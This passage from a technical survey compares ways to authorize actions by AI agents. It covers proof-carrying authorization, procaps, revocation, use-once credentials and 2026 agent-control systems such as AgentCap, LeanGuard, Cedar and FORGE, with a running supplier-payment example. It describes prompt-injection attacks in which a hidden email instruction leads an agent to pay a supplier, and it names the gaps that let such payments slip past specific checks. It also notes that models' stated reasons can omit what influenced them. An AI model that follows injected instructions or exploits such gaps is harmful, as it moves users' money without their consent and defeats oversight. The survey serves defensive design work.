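Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, added proof-carrying authorization to a standard web server and browser. In their running example, a professor has put exam answers on a web page for students in the course CS101, who may read them from 8 p.m. The university registrar keeps the class list. At 9 p.m. a student tries to open the page, and a small program on her computer, called a proxy, handles the exchange:

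1. The proxy requests the page. The server replies with a challenge, which is the statement that the proxy must prove: `Server says goal(page, session)`. In words, the server agrees that this page may be read in this session. The session is a long random string that the server has just generated.
2. The proxy signs the statement `goal(page, session)` with the student's key, which gives `Student says goal(page, session)`. It tries to prove the challenge from this alone and fails.
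3. The proxy requests the rule for the page. The server returns a signed statement that if it is not before 8 p.m., and the principal `Registrar.CS101` says that reading the page is fine, then it is fine. (`Registrar.CS101` is a name that the registrar has created for members of the class.)
4. The rule depends on the server's clock, which the proxy can't read directly. The student's clock shows 9 p.m., so the proxy assumes that the server's clock is between 8:55 and 9:05. The proof still fails, because nothing connects the student with CS101.
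5. The registrar's public key comes with a web address where the registrar publishes credentials. The proxy follows it and finds a signed statement that the student's key speaks for `Registrar.CS101` until the end of the semester.
6. The proxy can now complete the proof. The student's request counts as a request from `Registrar.CS101`, the time condition holds, and the server's rule gives the conclusion. The proxy sends the page request again with the challenge and its proof.

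The challenge is an example of an obligation, the exact statement that someone must prove before a particular request can go through. The server sets one obligation for each directory level in the page's address, and it reveals the rules for a directory's contents only to clients that have proved they may access that directory.

In the proof language, a line that has a statement but no derivation is an axiom, so a dishonest client could submit the challenge itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. The server therefore rejects any proof that contains the client's own axioms. It adds the necessary axioms itself, stating the current time and, once it has verified each signature, which key signed which statement. It also confirms that the proof ends in the right challenge. The proof checker goes through the steps only after these checks pass.

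If the proof passes, the server sends the page and records the challenge as proved for this session. When the student opens the page again, the session string is enough, although the server still rechecks any condition that may have expired. Anyone who stole the string could also use it, so the proxy and server send it only over an encrypted connection.

Alice's company would have to change this arrangement to use it for payments, because paying an invoice twice does harm, unlike reading a page twice. Each challenge would need to contain the supplier, amount and invoice number instead of a page address, and the random string would have to be new for every payment instead of every session.

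Bauer and colleagues measured how long their prototype took to fetch the page:

| Situation | Time |
|---|---|
| No access control | 50 ms |
| Valid session, no new proof needed | 175 ms |
| New proof, all credentials already at hand | 600 ms |
| New proof, one credential to fetch | 989 ms |
| First visit, all caches empty | 3,219 ms |

A longer chain of delegations would add about 0.6 seconds per link, because each time the proxy fails to build a proof, it has to fetch another credential and try again. The measured example left out the time condition. Even with every credential at hand, building a proof took at least 200 milliseconds, and it took longer as the proxy accumulated more facts.

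Much of that delay came from the general-purpose theorem prover in the prototype. Bauer later wrote a similar prover in the programming language Prolog that typically reached a decision in about 5 milliseconds. This was roughly a hundred times faster, although the comparison is loose because the two provers ran on different platforms. Network requests for credentials are harder to eliminate, since the need for one credential may become clear only after the proxy reads another, but caching helps on later visits.

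### Exchanging a proof for a capability

A half-second delay is tolerable for a web page or a supplier payment, but a file system may perform several thousand operations a second, which leaves microseconds for each decision. In *A Proof-Carrying File System*, Garg and Pfenning report that an earlier version of their system caused visible delays because it checked the proof and signatures at every access. They solved this by checking the proof in advance and exchanging it for a capability, which they call a procap, short for "proven capability".

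The exchange is complicated because permission may depend on facts that change in the meantime. Garg and Pfenning designed a logic, BL, that separates two kinds of changeable fact. The formula `s @ [u1, u2]` means that s holds from time u1 to u2. Other formulas describe the state of the file system, such as who owns a file or what security label it has.

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants to read a file labeled "secret". Under one of Garg and Pfenning's example policies, she must be an employee, have sufficient clearance and get permission from the file's owner. The personnel department has certified her employment and clearance for 2007 to 2009, and the owner has given permission for 2008 to 2009. Her software builds a proof from these credentials and sends it to a trusted checker.

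The checker verifies the signatures and the logical steps. It can't determine in advance when she will open the file or what label the file will have then, so it copies those conditions into the procap. The procap authorizes her to read the file if the date is in 2008 or 2009, the same person still owns the file, and the label is still "secret". The checker signs the procap with a secret key that it shares with the file system's reference monitor, so users can't forge one. When she opens the file, the monitor checks the signature and the conditions but doesn't recheck the proof.

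Garg and Pfenning prove that this shortcut gives the same guarantee as checking the whole proof at the moment of access. A proof is valid at that moment if and only if it yields a procap whose conditions hold then. The theorem does not cover credentials that have since been withdrawn, which the system did not handle.

For the Acme payment, a procap might look like this:

```
permits:    Agent, pay(Acme, 900, 4417)
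state:      paid(4417) + 900 ≤ 1000
time:       today ≤ month_end
signature:  from the proof checker
```

The agent could prepare the proof in the morning and pay in the afternoon. If Alice had paid 500 euros towards the invoice at lunchtime, the state condition would fail and the monitor would refuse the payment. The condition would also stop the agent from using the procap twice, as long as the monitor updates the ledger before it processes another request.

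The state conditions refer only to the moment of access, so a policy that depends on an earlier state needs a record that still exists, such as the ledger or a dated credential. Garg and Pfenning defend this restriction because it makes the policy's author specify what evidence of the past the monitor will need. Explicit times are more flexible: a rule in BL can let former students keep whatever access they had on graduation day for 180 days afterward.

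To test whether the logic could express a realistic policy, they and their colleagues formalised rules for access to classified information in the United States. The resulting policy had about 50 fixed rules and included background checks that expire after five years.

The measurements compared the file system with an otherwise similar one that made no access checks. Reading a file's details took 42 microseconds with the procap in memory, against 28 without access checks. It took 173 microseconds when the monitor had to load the procap from disk. Reading and writing large files was about 4 to 5% slower. Creating files was more than three times slower and deleting them nearly eight times slower, because the system made six default procaps for every new file and removed them afterwards. Unpacking, compiling and deleting the source code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, took 126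 seconds, against 114 without access checks. An ordinary Linux file system took 94 seconds, so much of the total slowdown came from the prototype's general design rather than the access checks.

The good figures for reading and writing depend on a default that weakens the time conditions. The monitor checks a procap when a program opens a file, but not at each later read or write, so a program that opens a file a minute before its permission expires can go on reading after it expires. Administrators can turn on the additional checks, and Garg and Pfenning found that these made no significant difference to speed as long as the procaps stayed in memory.

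### Withdrawing a credential

Suppose Alice's delegation to her agent runs until the end of the month, but on the 10th she discovers that someone has stolen the agent's key. She needs to revoke the delegation, which means withdrawing a signed statement before it expires. Revocation is awkward to express in the logics described so far, because in them extra information can add conclusions but never remove them. If "Alice has revoked credential 58" cancels an earlier conclusion, a monitor that hasn't received the message will wrongly allow the payment, and an attacker may try to block the message.

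The simplest remedy is to issue credentials that last only a day and not renew them after a theft. Alice would have to sign a new one every morning, and the thief could still use the current one until it expired. Bauer describes an alternative that keeps the logic's behaviour intact. A long-lived credential has no effect by itself. It counts only in combination with a current revocation list signed by the same principal:

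| Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cert(Alice, F, 58)` | Alice signed statement F as credential 58. |
| `Alice signed revlist(T1, T2, L)` | Alice signed the list L of revoked credentials, valid from T1 to T2. |
| `now < T2` | The list has not expired. |
| `58 is not in L` | Alice had not revoked this credential when she signed the list. |

The requester can derive `Alice says F` from these four premises. If the list is missing, the derivation fails and the monitor refuses the payment, because wrongly refusing a payment is safer than wrongly approving one. Someone who steals the agent's key could still present an earlier list while it remains valid, so the interval between T1 and T2 determines how long a stolen key stays useful.

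Procaps complicate revocation further, because a procap may already exist when Alice revokes the credential behind it. Garg and Pfenning proposed two solutions but implemented neither. In the first, each procap would name every credential used in its proof, and the monitor would check those names against a revocation list at each access. Revocation would take effect immediately, but every access would be slower. In the second, only the proof checker would consult the list, and procaps would expire quickly. Access would stay fast, but revocation would take effect only once existing procaps had expired.

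Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning built the version in which revocation takes effect immediately in *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, and found that it added little work. Each credential beyond the first added about 0.02 milliseconds to an access, and a list of 10,000 revoked credentials was hardly slower to search than a list of 1,000. In two tests that compiled software, checking one credential per permission for revocation added less than 5% to the running time in one and about 1% in the other.

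### Credentials that work once

The same system supports credentials that authorize a single access. In the researchers' example, a customer of an online film service can exchange a ticket for 30 days of access to one film, but only once. The purchasing department at Alice's company could use such a credential to approve one payment for one delivery.

Ordinary logic cannot express this, because a statement remains available after someone uses it. From `s` and `s → t` one can infer `t` and still have `s` to use again. Morgenstern and colleagues therefore added ideas from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In linear logic, an inference can use up its premises. They write `K once A` for a statement by K that a proof can use only once, alongside the usual `K says A` for statements it can use repeatedly.

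Suppose that Purchasing has signed a use-once approval for invoice 4417, and that company policy exchanges one approval for one payment:

```
Purchasing once approved(Acme, 4417)
approval and request are exchanged for:  pay(Acme, 900, 4417)
```

A proof of the payment consumes the approval, so the same proof cannot use that approval for a second payment. But the logic cannot prevent the agent from sending the same credential later with a new proof. To prevent this, the monitor needs a record of the credentials it has already accepted, which Morgenstern and colleagues keep in a central database.

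A database alone would be enough to prevent reuse of use-once credentials. According to Morgenstern and colleagues, the operating system Nexus tracks these credentials in the monitor, and its logic does not distinguish them from other credentials. The drawback is that software may build a proof that uses such a credential twice and accept it as correct, but the monitor will then refuse it. If the logic also tracks uses, the requester discovers the mistake while building the proof.

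Two requests that rely on the same approval might arrive at the same moment. If the monitor checked both before recording either, it would allow two payments. To prevent this, it locks the database and performs the remaining steps as a single unit. It confirms that nobody has revoked the credentials and that the single-use credentials are unused, marks the single-use ones as used, and then grants access.

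The monitor marks the credential as used before it grants access, because with the opposite order a crash between the two steps could leave the credential available for a second access. If the computer crashes after the monitor has marked the credential but before it has granted access, the credential is used up without access being granted, and an administrator can restore it from the logs. For a payment, the administrator would first have to find out from the bank whether the money had gone.

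Marking a credential as used is slow because the monitor has to write to the database. In one test, reading a file's details took 2.6 milliseconds with no use-once credentials and 156 milliseconds with one. Each further credential added about 1 millisecond. This delay would be unacceptable for most file operations, but it matters little for a payment. A credential can also cause it only once, because it can be used only once.

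A central database suits a single file system or one company's payments. If the bank and the company each kept their own records, they would have to agree on which credentials had been used up. Morgenstern and colleagues mention an earlier distributed design by Bowers and others, in which a separate trusted party tracks each credential and the parties run a contract-signing protocol before access. Morgenstern and colleagues considered this design too slow, and unnecessary for a file system.

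### The work left to the requester

These systems simplify the monitor largely by moving work to the requester. Someone has to write software that finds proofs, and its reliability depends on how much of the logic it covers. The web proxy always finds a proof if one exists, but only within the restricted set of rules it uses. Its designers had to choose the order in which it tries those rules, because a poor order can make it search long branches that contain no proof. Garg and Pfenning likewise provide a search program for a limited part of BL, because no program can decide the whole logic. Users may construct proofs in any other way, so an AI agent could try to do it.

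Even a perfect prover can fail if it lacks a credential. The web proxy finds credentials through the addresses that come with public keys, so it depends on every organisation publishing its statements in the right place. The file system's designers assumed that administrators would give users the credentials they need and keep their own signing keys secure. They also left out tools for writing policies.

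A user has to obtain procaps before running a program or adapt the program to obtain them as it runs. Garg and Pfenning expect their design to perform best when someone can predict which files a program will need. An AI agent often chooses its next tool call only after reading the result of the last one, so its software would have to build many of the proofs during the task. The time to find a proof would then matter as much as the time to check one.

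A proof may also depend on a state that doesn't exist yet. If the analyst's file is due to be labeled "secret" tomorrow, a search today will fail even though the access would be permissible tomorrow. In its interactive mode, the search program prompts the user for the expected state. A wrong answer doesn't endanger the file, because the monitor checks the actual state later, but it leaves the user with a useless procap.

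The more expressive logics also make policies harder to write. Morgenstern and colleagues warn that a policy in their logic may have consequences its author did not intend, and they call for tools to explore those consequences. For the film service, they suggest proving that nothing one customer says can affect another customer's permissions.

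## What a token, a log, an explanation and a proof each establish

In the systems described so far, a proof is a derivation that a program can check line by line. Designers of agent systems now use the word more loosely. In papers and draft standards from 2026, a "proof" can also be a signature showing possession of a key, a bundle of records about an action, or a constraint solver's output. All can be useful evidence about the Acme payment, but they support different conclusions.

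| Object | Contents for the Acme payment | Maker | What a valid one establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token chain | Permission to call `pay`, with limits on the arguments | A token server, then each agent that delegates | The permission began with a trusted key and nobody widened it | Whether the agent has already paid invoice 4417 |
| Delegation receipt | Alice's terms and a fingerprint of the agent's instructions | Alice, before the agent starts | Alice's key approved these exact terms | Whether the terms were sensible |
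| Decision record | The call, the time and the answer "allow" | A policy service | The service gave this answer | Whether the answer was right |
| Evidence bundle | Approvals, logs, destination and outcome | The software around the agent | The records fit together and nobody has altered them since | Whether the records are true |
| Stated reason | "Acme's invoice is due and within the limit" | The agent's model | The model produced this text | Whether the text is true or had any influence on the call |
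| Checked claims | Tool, payee, amount, risk and sources, in fixed fields | The model, then a server that compares them with its own facts | The description agrees with the server's facts | Whether those facts are right |
| Judge's verdict | "Pass" or "fail", with a rationale | A second language model | The judge found no conflict | Whether it would decide the same way again |
| Derivation | Premises and steps that end in "the agent may pay" | Anyone | The conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the premises are true and the policy is right |

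### Where a signature stops

Suppose the company's ledger service signs the statement `paid(4417) = 0`. A valid signature shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it, so the monitor can record `Ledger says (paid(4417) = 0)`.

The signature doesn't make the statement true. A colleague of Alice's may have paid the invoice by hand an hour ago, and the signature would still be valid even though the ledger hadn't yet recorded the payment. The monitor can rely on the statement only if the policy gives the ledger control over that subject.

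A signed statement about compliance has the same limits. If a policy service signs "this payment complies with Alice's policy", the bank knows that the service reached this conclusion, but not whether the conclusion follows from the policy. The service may have a bug or an old copy of the supplier list. If the bank checks a derivation instead, it only has to trust the premises and its own checker, not the service's reasoning.

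### Tokens that can only get narrower

An ordinary access token often lets its holder use a whole service. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. The holder can issue a narrower token to another agent without contacting the original issuer. "Attenuating" means authority can shrink or stay the same at each step, but can't grow. The proposal is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and has no formal endorsement. A later IETF draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), takes the same approach, and the plan is for the two to converge.

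Suppose Alice's company issues a token to a coordinating agent, which then issues one to a payment agent:

| | Coordinating agent's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `pay` | `pay` |
| Supplier | Acme or Brill | Acme |
| Amount | at most 1,000 euros | at most 900 euros |
| Invoice | any | 4417 |
| Expires | 12:00 | 10:30 |

The payment agent presents both tokens to the payment tool, which needs only the company's public key to check them. The checker confirms that the company signed the first token and that the coordinating agent signed the second. It also checks a hash, a short fingerprint of the first token's exact text, so that nobody can attach the second token to a different parent. Then it compares the two tokens' permissions. Finally, the payment agent must sign the tool name, the exact arguments and the current time with its own key, so a thief who copies the tokens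 can't use them without that key.

The checker needs a little logical reasoning to establish that the first token allows every call that the second allows. This is easy for numbers and lists but can be hard for text patterns. Niyikiza's March 2026 version therefore lets one regular expression replace another only if the two are identical. This rule may reject a token that is narrower, but it never accepts a wider one. A valid chain thus establishes both who signed it and that the last permission lies within the first.

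However, the limits apply to each call separately. Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens don't restrict the number or order of permitted calls. The payment agent could pay Acme 900 euros twice before 10:30 by signing a new request each time. For payments and other irreversible actions, the draft requires the checker to remember past requests, which stops a copied request but not a newly signed one. The draft also has no way to revoke a token and relies on short lifetimes instead.

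Neil, a reviewer on the mailing list for OAuth, the family of standards that the draft extends, raised another problem. Issuing a narrower token leaves the parent token valid. The payment tool would reject the parent token from the payment agent, which lacks the key to sign for it. But Neil worried that messages between agents might not have this protection, so the payment agent could send the parent token back to the coordinating agent.

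*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate token for each call. The agent proposes a call and declares a purpose, and a policy engine outside the model checks seven conditions, including that the purpose is on the list for that tool and that sensitive arguments have support from a trusted source. In the sample policy for bank transfers, a token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Because the model supplies the purpose, the engine doesn't treat it as evidence of good behaviour. The purpose only ties the token to a use that the policy permits. An agent can delegate its token within the same session, but only for the same action and resource, and never with a longer lifetime or more calls.

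The condition on arguments addresses prompt injection. AgentCap refuses a payment if the payee appears only in untrusted text, such as a hidden instruction in an email. Brill, however, is also on the approved list. If the company treats that list as trusted, this test won't stop a payment to Brill that the email asks for.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Successful attacks fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. On tasks without an attack, completion rates fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. The researchers wrote the policies from the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions, so the results indicate what a well-fitted policy can achieve. They ran each condition only once. Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to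 produce a misleading text reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others exploited gaps in the policy, such as an argument that nobody had marked as sensitive.

AgentCap doesn't fully solve the duplicate payment problem either. Each token covers one call, but none of the seven conditions requires checking a ledger, so the engine could issue a second token for invoice 4417. The token also doesn't include the payee or the amount. The engine checks the arguments before it issues the token, but the trusted software between the agent and the tool has to ensure that the same arguments reach the bank.

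### Receipts and logs

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), another IETF draft, concerns the risk that the operator, the firm that builds and runs the agent, will change the agent's instructions after the user has agreed to them. The user would then have no evidence of what she had approved.

Under Nelson's protocol, Alice signs a receipt before the agent starts. The receipt contains the allowed and forbidden actions, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions. It then goes into an append-only log. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters or removes an entry in the middle breaks the link to the next. Hashes alone can't prevent whoever keeps the log from cutting off its most recent entries or showing different versions to different people. Nelson therefore recommends also sending summaries of the log to a second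 log with independent monitors.

Before each action, the agent runs up to 15 checks against the receipt. One recomputes the hash of the operator's instructions. If the firm that supplies Alice's agent adds "prefer Acme" after she signs, the hashes differ and the agent must stop. The check detects only changes, so it passes if "prefer Acme" was in the instructions from the start.

The agent performs this comparison and the operator builds the agent, so the result depends on the operator's honesty, although Nelson presents it as independent of the operator's own account. A dishonest operator could submit the old instructions for the check while running the agent on new ones. To rule this out, Alice would need separate evidence of what is running, such as the hardware measurement that the draft makes optional.

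Another check targets prompt injection. Alice can list the sources whose instructions the agent may follow, and the agent must refuse an action that came from any other source. However, the draft's algorithm skips this check if the action has no source label, so Brill's hidden instruction would get past the check whenever the agent's software failed to attach a label.

Uchibeke's agent passport system also produces a signed record at each tool call, with the agent, tool, arguments, decision and time. Checking a call took a median of 53 milliseconds. No language model helps make the decision, so the same inputs always give the same answer. An auditor who has the call, the passport and the policy can therefore rerun the evaluation, which is a much stronger check than verifying the signature. The auditor would need the inputs as they stood at the time, including the running total for any daily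 limit. Uchibeke assumes that the agent's software always triggers the check, and a call that bypassed it would leave no decision record.

### Evidence bundles

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, takes inspiration from proof-carrying code but uses "proof" to mean evidence that someone can inspect and replay. The certificate for an action has five parts:

- a description of the action, including the agent's permissions and the destination
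- receipts from the software that ran or checked the action
- records of human approval
- material for replaying the decision
- hashes or other means of detecting changes.

A replay recomputes the risk assessment and checks the result and the policy version against the stored record. Wang's system can also issue a "non-execution proof" documenting that an action did not run.

Some platforms let outside software pause a call until a person approves it, while others only report the call afterwards. Wang's certificate has a field that records which of these applied. This field would be especially useful to Alice's auditors, who could use it to tell whether an approval could have stopped the payment.

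Wang tested the system on 96 recorded actions from 24 scenarios on four types of platform. The system chose the expected response (allow, simulate first, ask for approval or block) every time, compared with 58% for a set of fixed rules. The scenarios are private, and Wang notes that the system's categories closely match those of the benchmark, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other cases. In a more informative second experiment, Wang removed the part that detects changes to the records. Every response was still correct, but none of the evidence summaries passed the stability test, so protecting the record was separate from deciding whether to allow the action.

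### Turning the agent's reason into claims

An agent can also give its own reason for a payment, such as "Acme's invoice is due, Acme is an approved supplier and the amount is within Alice's limit". This may be correct, but a model can produce equally fluent text for a fraudulent payment. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (a different Wang), cite research in which models' stated reasoning left out factors that had influenced their answers. They therefore don't use the explanation to find out why the model acted. Instead, they have the agent fill in a form whose claims a server can check:

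| Field | Agent's claim | What the server compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay an invoice | A record of what Alice requested |
| Tool | `pay` | The company's tool registry and the tools available for this task |
| Policy basis | The rule on supplier payments | The current policy |
| Effect | Pay Acme at most 950 euros | The actual call and Alice's limits |
| Risk | High | The company's own risk rating |
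| Untrusted sources | Acme's invoice, with its hash | The server's record of untrusted material |
| Evidence | Hashes of the request, policy and call | The current versions |

The form also has space for a free-text summary, but the server doesn't use it to decide. For amounts, the claim must cover the call and stay within the user's limit:

`amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount permitted`

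The Acme payment passes because the claimed amount, 950 euros, is at least the 900-euro payment and within Alice's 1,000-euro limit. A claim of 500 euros would fail because it understates the payment, and a claim of 5,000 would fail because it exceeds the limit.

The server denies the call if it finds a serious contradiction, such as a different payee or an undisclosed untrusted source. A person reviews the call if the problem is less serious, such as an understated risk or a fact the server can't look up. High-risk tools also require review, even when every claim matches. The server then applies the strictest result from this check and the ordinary access controls, so a good explanation can never give the agent a permission it lacks. A review produces only a draft, and the server must check the current facts again before an approved draft takes effect.

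Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test cases based on eight tasks, such as creating an expense or exporting records. Of these, 96 contained a serious contradiction. A smaller test used a prototype that turned accepted requests into drafts but never executed them. They compared four levels of checking:

| What the server checked | Contradictory cases allowed (of 96) | Contradictory cases that became drafts (of 48) |
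|---|---|---|
| Any explanation at all | 60 | 48 |
| Correctly filled-in form | 55 | 44 |
| Claims about the tool and its effect, against the call | 35 | 28 |
| All claims, against the server's facts | 0 | 0 |

The expected answers came from the software's own rules, so the zeros show that it follows those rules. The first row is more informative because it shows that when any explanation was acceptable, contradictory requests failed only if they involved a high-risk tool, which needed review anyway.

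The researchers also asked four language models to fill in the form for 12 tasks, twice each. The prompt supplied the server's facts, so the models only had to report them accurately. The server reached the expected decision in 71 of 96 attempts. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B succeeded every time, while Nemotron 3 Nano 30B succeeded in 7 of 24 attempts and often produced output the server couldn't parse. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in all 16 attempts that received a response. After one round of feedback, the total fell to 66, partly because more requests to the provider failed. The server never allowed an action it should have denied.

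A final test used 12 attacks based on AgentDojo's banking tasks. All four levels of checking kept the attacks from running immediately, because the banking tools were high-risk and required review. The full check denied them outright, because each call belonged to a different task from the one the user had requested. The explanations in this test were truthful, so the server detected the attacks by comparing the call with the request, which it could have done without an explanation.

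The agent could likewise describe the injected Brill payment honestly, including the email that prompted it. If the company's record of Alice's request covers any approved supplier, every claim matches that record, and Alice reviews the payment only because payments are high-risk. The method would work better if the company recorded what Alice wanted for each invoice.

### A second model's verdict

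Another language model might notice that Alice never asked for the Brill payment, even if the typed claims all match. Google offers this kind of check as a preview product (Pogorelec 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). A judge model outside the agent compares each proposed call with the company's plain-language rules and the user's request. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the system denies any call that violates a policy or departs from what the user intended. In one of Google's examples, a finance agent reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

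A model judge can apply a rule such as "don't pay for goods that nobody ordered" without anyone translating it into a policy language, but its verdict has no steps that a program can check. Although the system logs the judge's rationale, this is again a model's account of its own decision. Google warns that verdicts may vary, and recommends a trial run before enforcement and other controls alongside the judge.

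The judge's inputs are the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so it can take an earlier payment to Acme into account only if the payment appears in one of them. The system doesn't evaluate streamed model responses, so a company whose agent streams its output would need another check for the tool calls in those responses.

### A derivation and a solver's answer

A derivation lets the bank check for itself that the payment follows from Alice's policy. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses "proof" for a weaker result. Its system gives a constraint solver three formulas describing the current state *s*, the proposed action *j* and the safety rules Φ. If the solver finds values that make all three true together, the paper treats those values as an "unforgeable proof" that the action is consistent with the rules.

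An action can be consistent with the rules without being safe. Suppose the state contains no information about earlier payments on invoice 4417, and the rule is `paid(4417) + 900 ≤ 1000`. The solver can set `paid(4417) = 0` and report success, even if Acme received 900 euros yesterday. To prove the payment safe, the solver must show that no values compatible with the state and the action break the rule, i.e. that *s* ∧ *j* ∧ ¬Φ has no solution. The two tests give the same answer if the state and the action fix every value that appears in the rules. In Alice's case, the solver therefore needs the ledger total.

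## Policy engines proved correct once

Given the ledger total, a solver or an ordinary policy engine can decide whether Alice's policy allows the Acme payment without help from the agent. But a bug in the engine could let through payments the policy forbids, so the company needs a reason to trust it. Engineers can provide one by proving, when they build the engine, that its decisions match the meaning of the policy it runs. That one proof covers every later call, so the agent sends only the call.

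Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built an engine of this kind for AI agents. They wrote it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof system, so the program that decides live calls and the theorems about it share the same definitions.

### From a proposed call to a decision

The model proposes an ordinary tool call and never writes proofs, rules or records of approval. LeanGuard holds the call and treats it as untrusted. An adapter, trusted software written for the particular application, then takes a snapshot of the company's systems and derives the facts the policy needs, such as the total already paid on invoice 4417. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence. If Brill claims in an email that Alice has approved a payment, the claim cannot satisfy a rule requiring her approval.

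A genuine approval is tied to one exact action, its arguments and the state of the company's records at the time, and it works only once. If Alice approves a payment of 900 euros for invoice 4417, her approval can't authorize 950 euros or a second payment.

A LeanGuard policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit puts an action in an authorized class, and without one the engine refuses the action. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold. A forbid blocks the action whatever the other rules allow. Alice's policy might look like this:

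| Kind | Rule | The Acme call |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The tool is `pay` | Holds |
| Requirement | The supplier is on the approved list | Holds |
| Requirement | `paid(invoice) + amount ≤ 1000` | Holds: 0 + 900 |
| Requirement | The month has not ended | Holds |
| Requirement | The agent has opened this invoice at some earlier point | Holds |
| Forbid | Purchasing has marked the invoice as disputed | Does not hold |

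The rule about opening the invoice depends on earlier events. LeanGuard has three operators for such rules. `ONCE` means that a matching event occurred earlier, `PREVIOUS` means that a property held at the preceding relevant event, and `SINCE` means that a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. A rule can limit each operator to a time window or to events that concern one customer or resource. Without a limit to one customer or resource, opening Brill's invoice would satisfy the rule for Acme's.

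The history must also include payments whose outcome is still unknown. Suppose the agent pays Acme, the bank takes a minute to respond, and the agent tries again while the ledger still shows no payment. LeanGuard records a reservation before it runs a tool, so a rule that allows one payment per invoice can block the second attempt. If the outcome stays unknown, the reservation stays in place and the engine doesn't retry the payment automatically.

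The full decision depends on a context *c*, which consists of the proposed call, the evidence from the adapter and the history. If *P*, *R* and *F* are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call, then:

```
allow  ⇔  some p in P holds in c
          and every r in R holds in c
          and no f in F holds in c
          and the evaluation of c produced no errors
```

The last line matters when data are missing. Suppose the purchasing system is down, so nobody can check whether the invoice is disputed. An engine might treat "disputed" as false, skip the forbid rule, and allow the payment. LeanGuard distinguishes an error from a false answer and refuses the call.

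### The theorem and its premises

A proof that a policy engine is correct needs a definition of the right answer that doesn't come from the engine's own code. Sankar and colleagues take their definition from LeanLTL, a Lean library for reasoning about sequences of events. LeanLTL's operators refer to the future, so the researchers order the history from newest to oldest, which lets them express "at some earlier point" as "eventually."

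They prove that, for every history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies this independent definition. They then extend the result to the whole decision, including the error condition. The resulting theorem is that, for every policy in the language and every context, any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formula above. Lean checks the proofs when the company builds the policy, and no one constructs a proof when the agent makes a call. A script rejects any theorem that depends on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

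The theorem protects Alice's company only under further conditions, including complete mediation and fidelity (the recorded facts must match what has happened in the world). If the adapter reads the wrong ledger, the engine will correctly apply the policy to a false total. The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation with a customer into a record of consent.

### Proved models and tested code

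LeanGuard runs the code that its theorems describe. AWS engineers took a different approach with Cedar, their open-source policy language, which now controls the tool traffic that agents send through the company's AgentCore Gateway. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the engineers wrote a short model of the language in Lean and proved properties of the model, but wrote the production engine separately in Rust. They generate millions of random policies and requests and check that both programs give the same answer.

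*Cedar* (2024) proves seven properties of its policy engine model. For example, a request fails if any forbid rule applies or if no permit rule does, and the order of the rules never matters. The engine can also skip rules irrelevant to a request without changing its decision. In the paper's tests of one way of writing policies, skipping these rules made authorization 10 to 18 times faster on average.

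Disselkoen and colleagues decided against running the Lean code directly, though doing so would have removed the need for random tests. Their reasons were that few developers know Lean and that failures in its generated code would be hard to trace. Their model is 1,673 lines long and the production code is 15,693, partly because the production code includes optimizations, a parser and helpful error messages.

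Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing found 21 more. The tests missed others, including one in the production version of the operator that checks whether someone belongs to a group. The developers fixed it, but a bug like this could give a clerk the finance department's permissions even though every theorem about the Lean model remained true.

Cedar also treats missing data differently from LeanGuard. Its engine ignores any rule that causes an error. Suppose a forbid rule blocks payments that would bring the total paid on an invoice above 1,000 euros, but the request omits the amount already paid. The engine then ignores the forbid rule, and a permit rule can let the payment through. Cedar has a validator to prevent this. If the validator accepts a policy and each request contains the data that the company has declared, no rule can fail with a type error.

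Cedar evaluates each request separately, so Alice's company would have to supply the ledger total with each call. AWS has since released an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

### Rules about what influenced a call

FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues that blocks emails with suspicious origins, records more than a list of past calls. It keeps a graph in which an arrow from one event to another means that the earlier event may have influenced the later one. Policies are Datalog rules over this graph. Alice's company could use such rules against Brill's email:

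```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Tainted(a), not Ordered(a).
```

The first two lines pass the label "tainted" along any chain of events that starts with untrusted text. The third blocks a tainted payment unless the purchasing department has recorded an order for it. Acme's invoice is also untrusted text, so the payments to Acme and Brill are both tainted, but only Acme's has a recorded order.

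Palumbo and colleagues argue from the design of their reference monitor that a forbidden action never runs. They use an existing Datalog engine, Soufflé, to evaluate the rules. Their guarantee has the same two conditions as LeanGuard's, and fidelity here includes getting the arrows right. An extra arrow may block a harmless payment. A missing arrow could hide the influence of Brill's email, which could happen if, for example, a tool starts several tasks at once and one of them sends a message that FORGE does not record.

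### What enforcement cost

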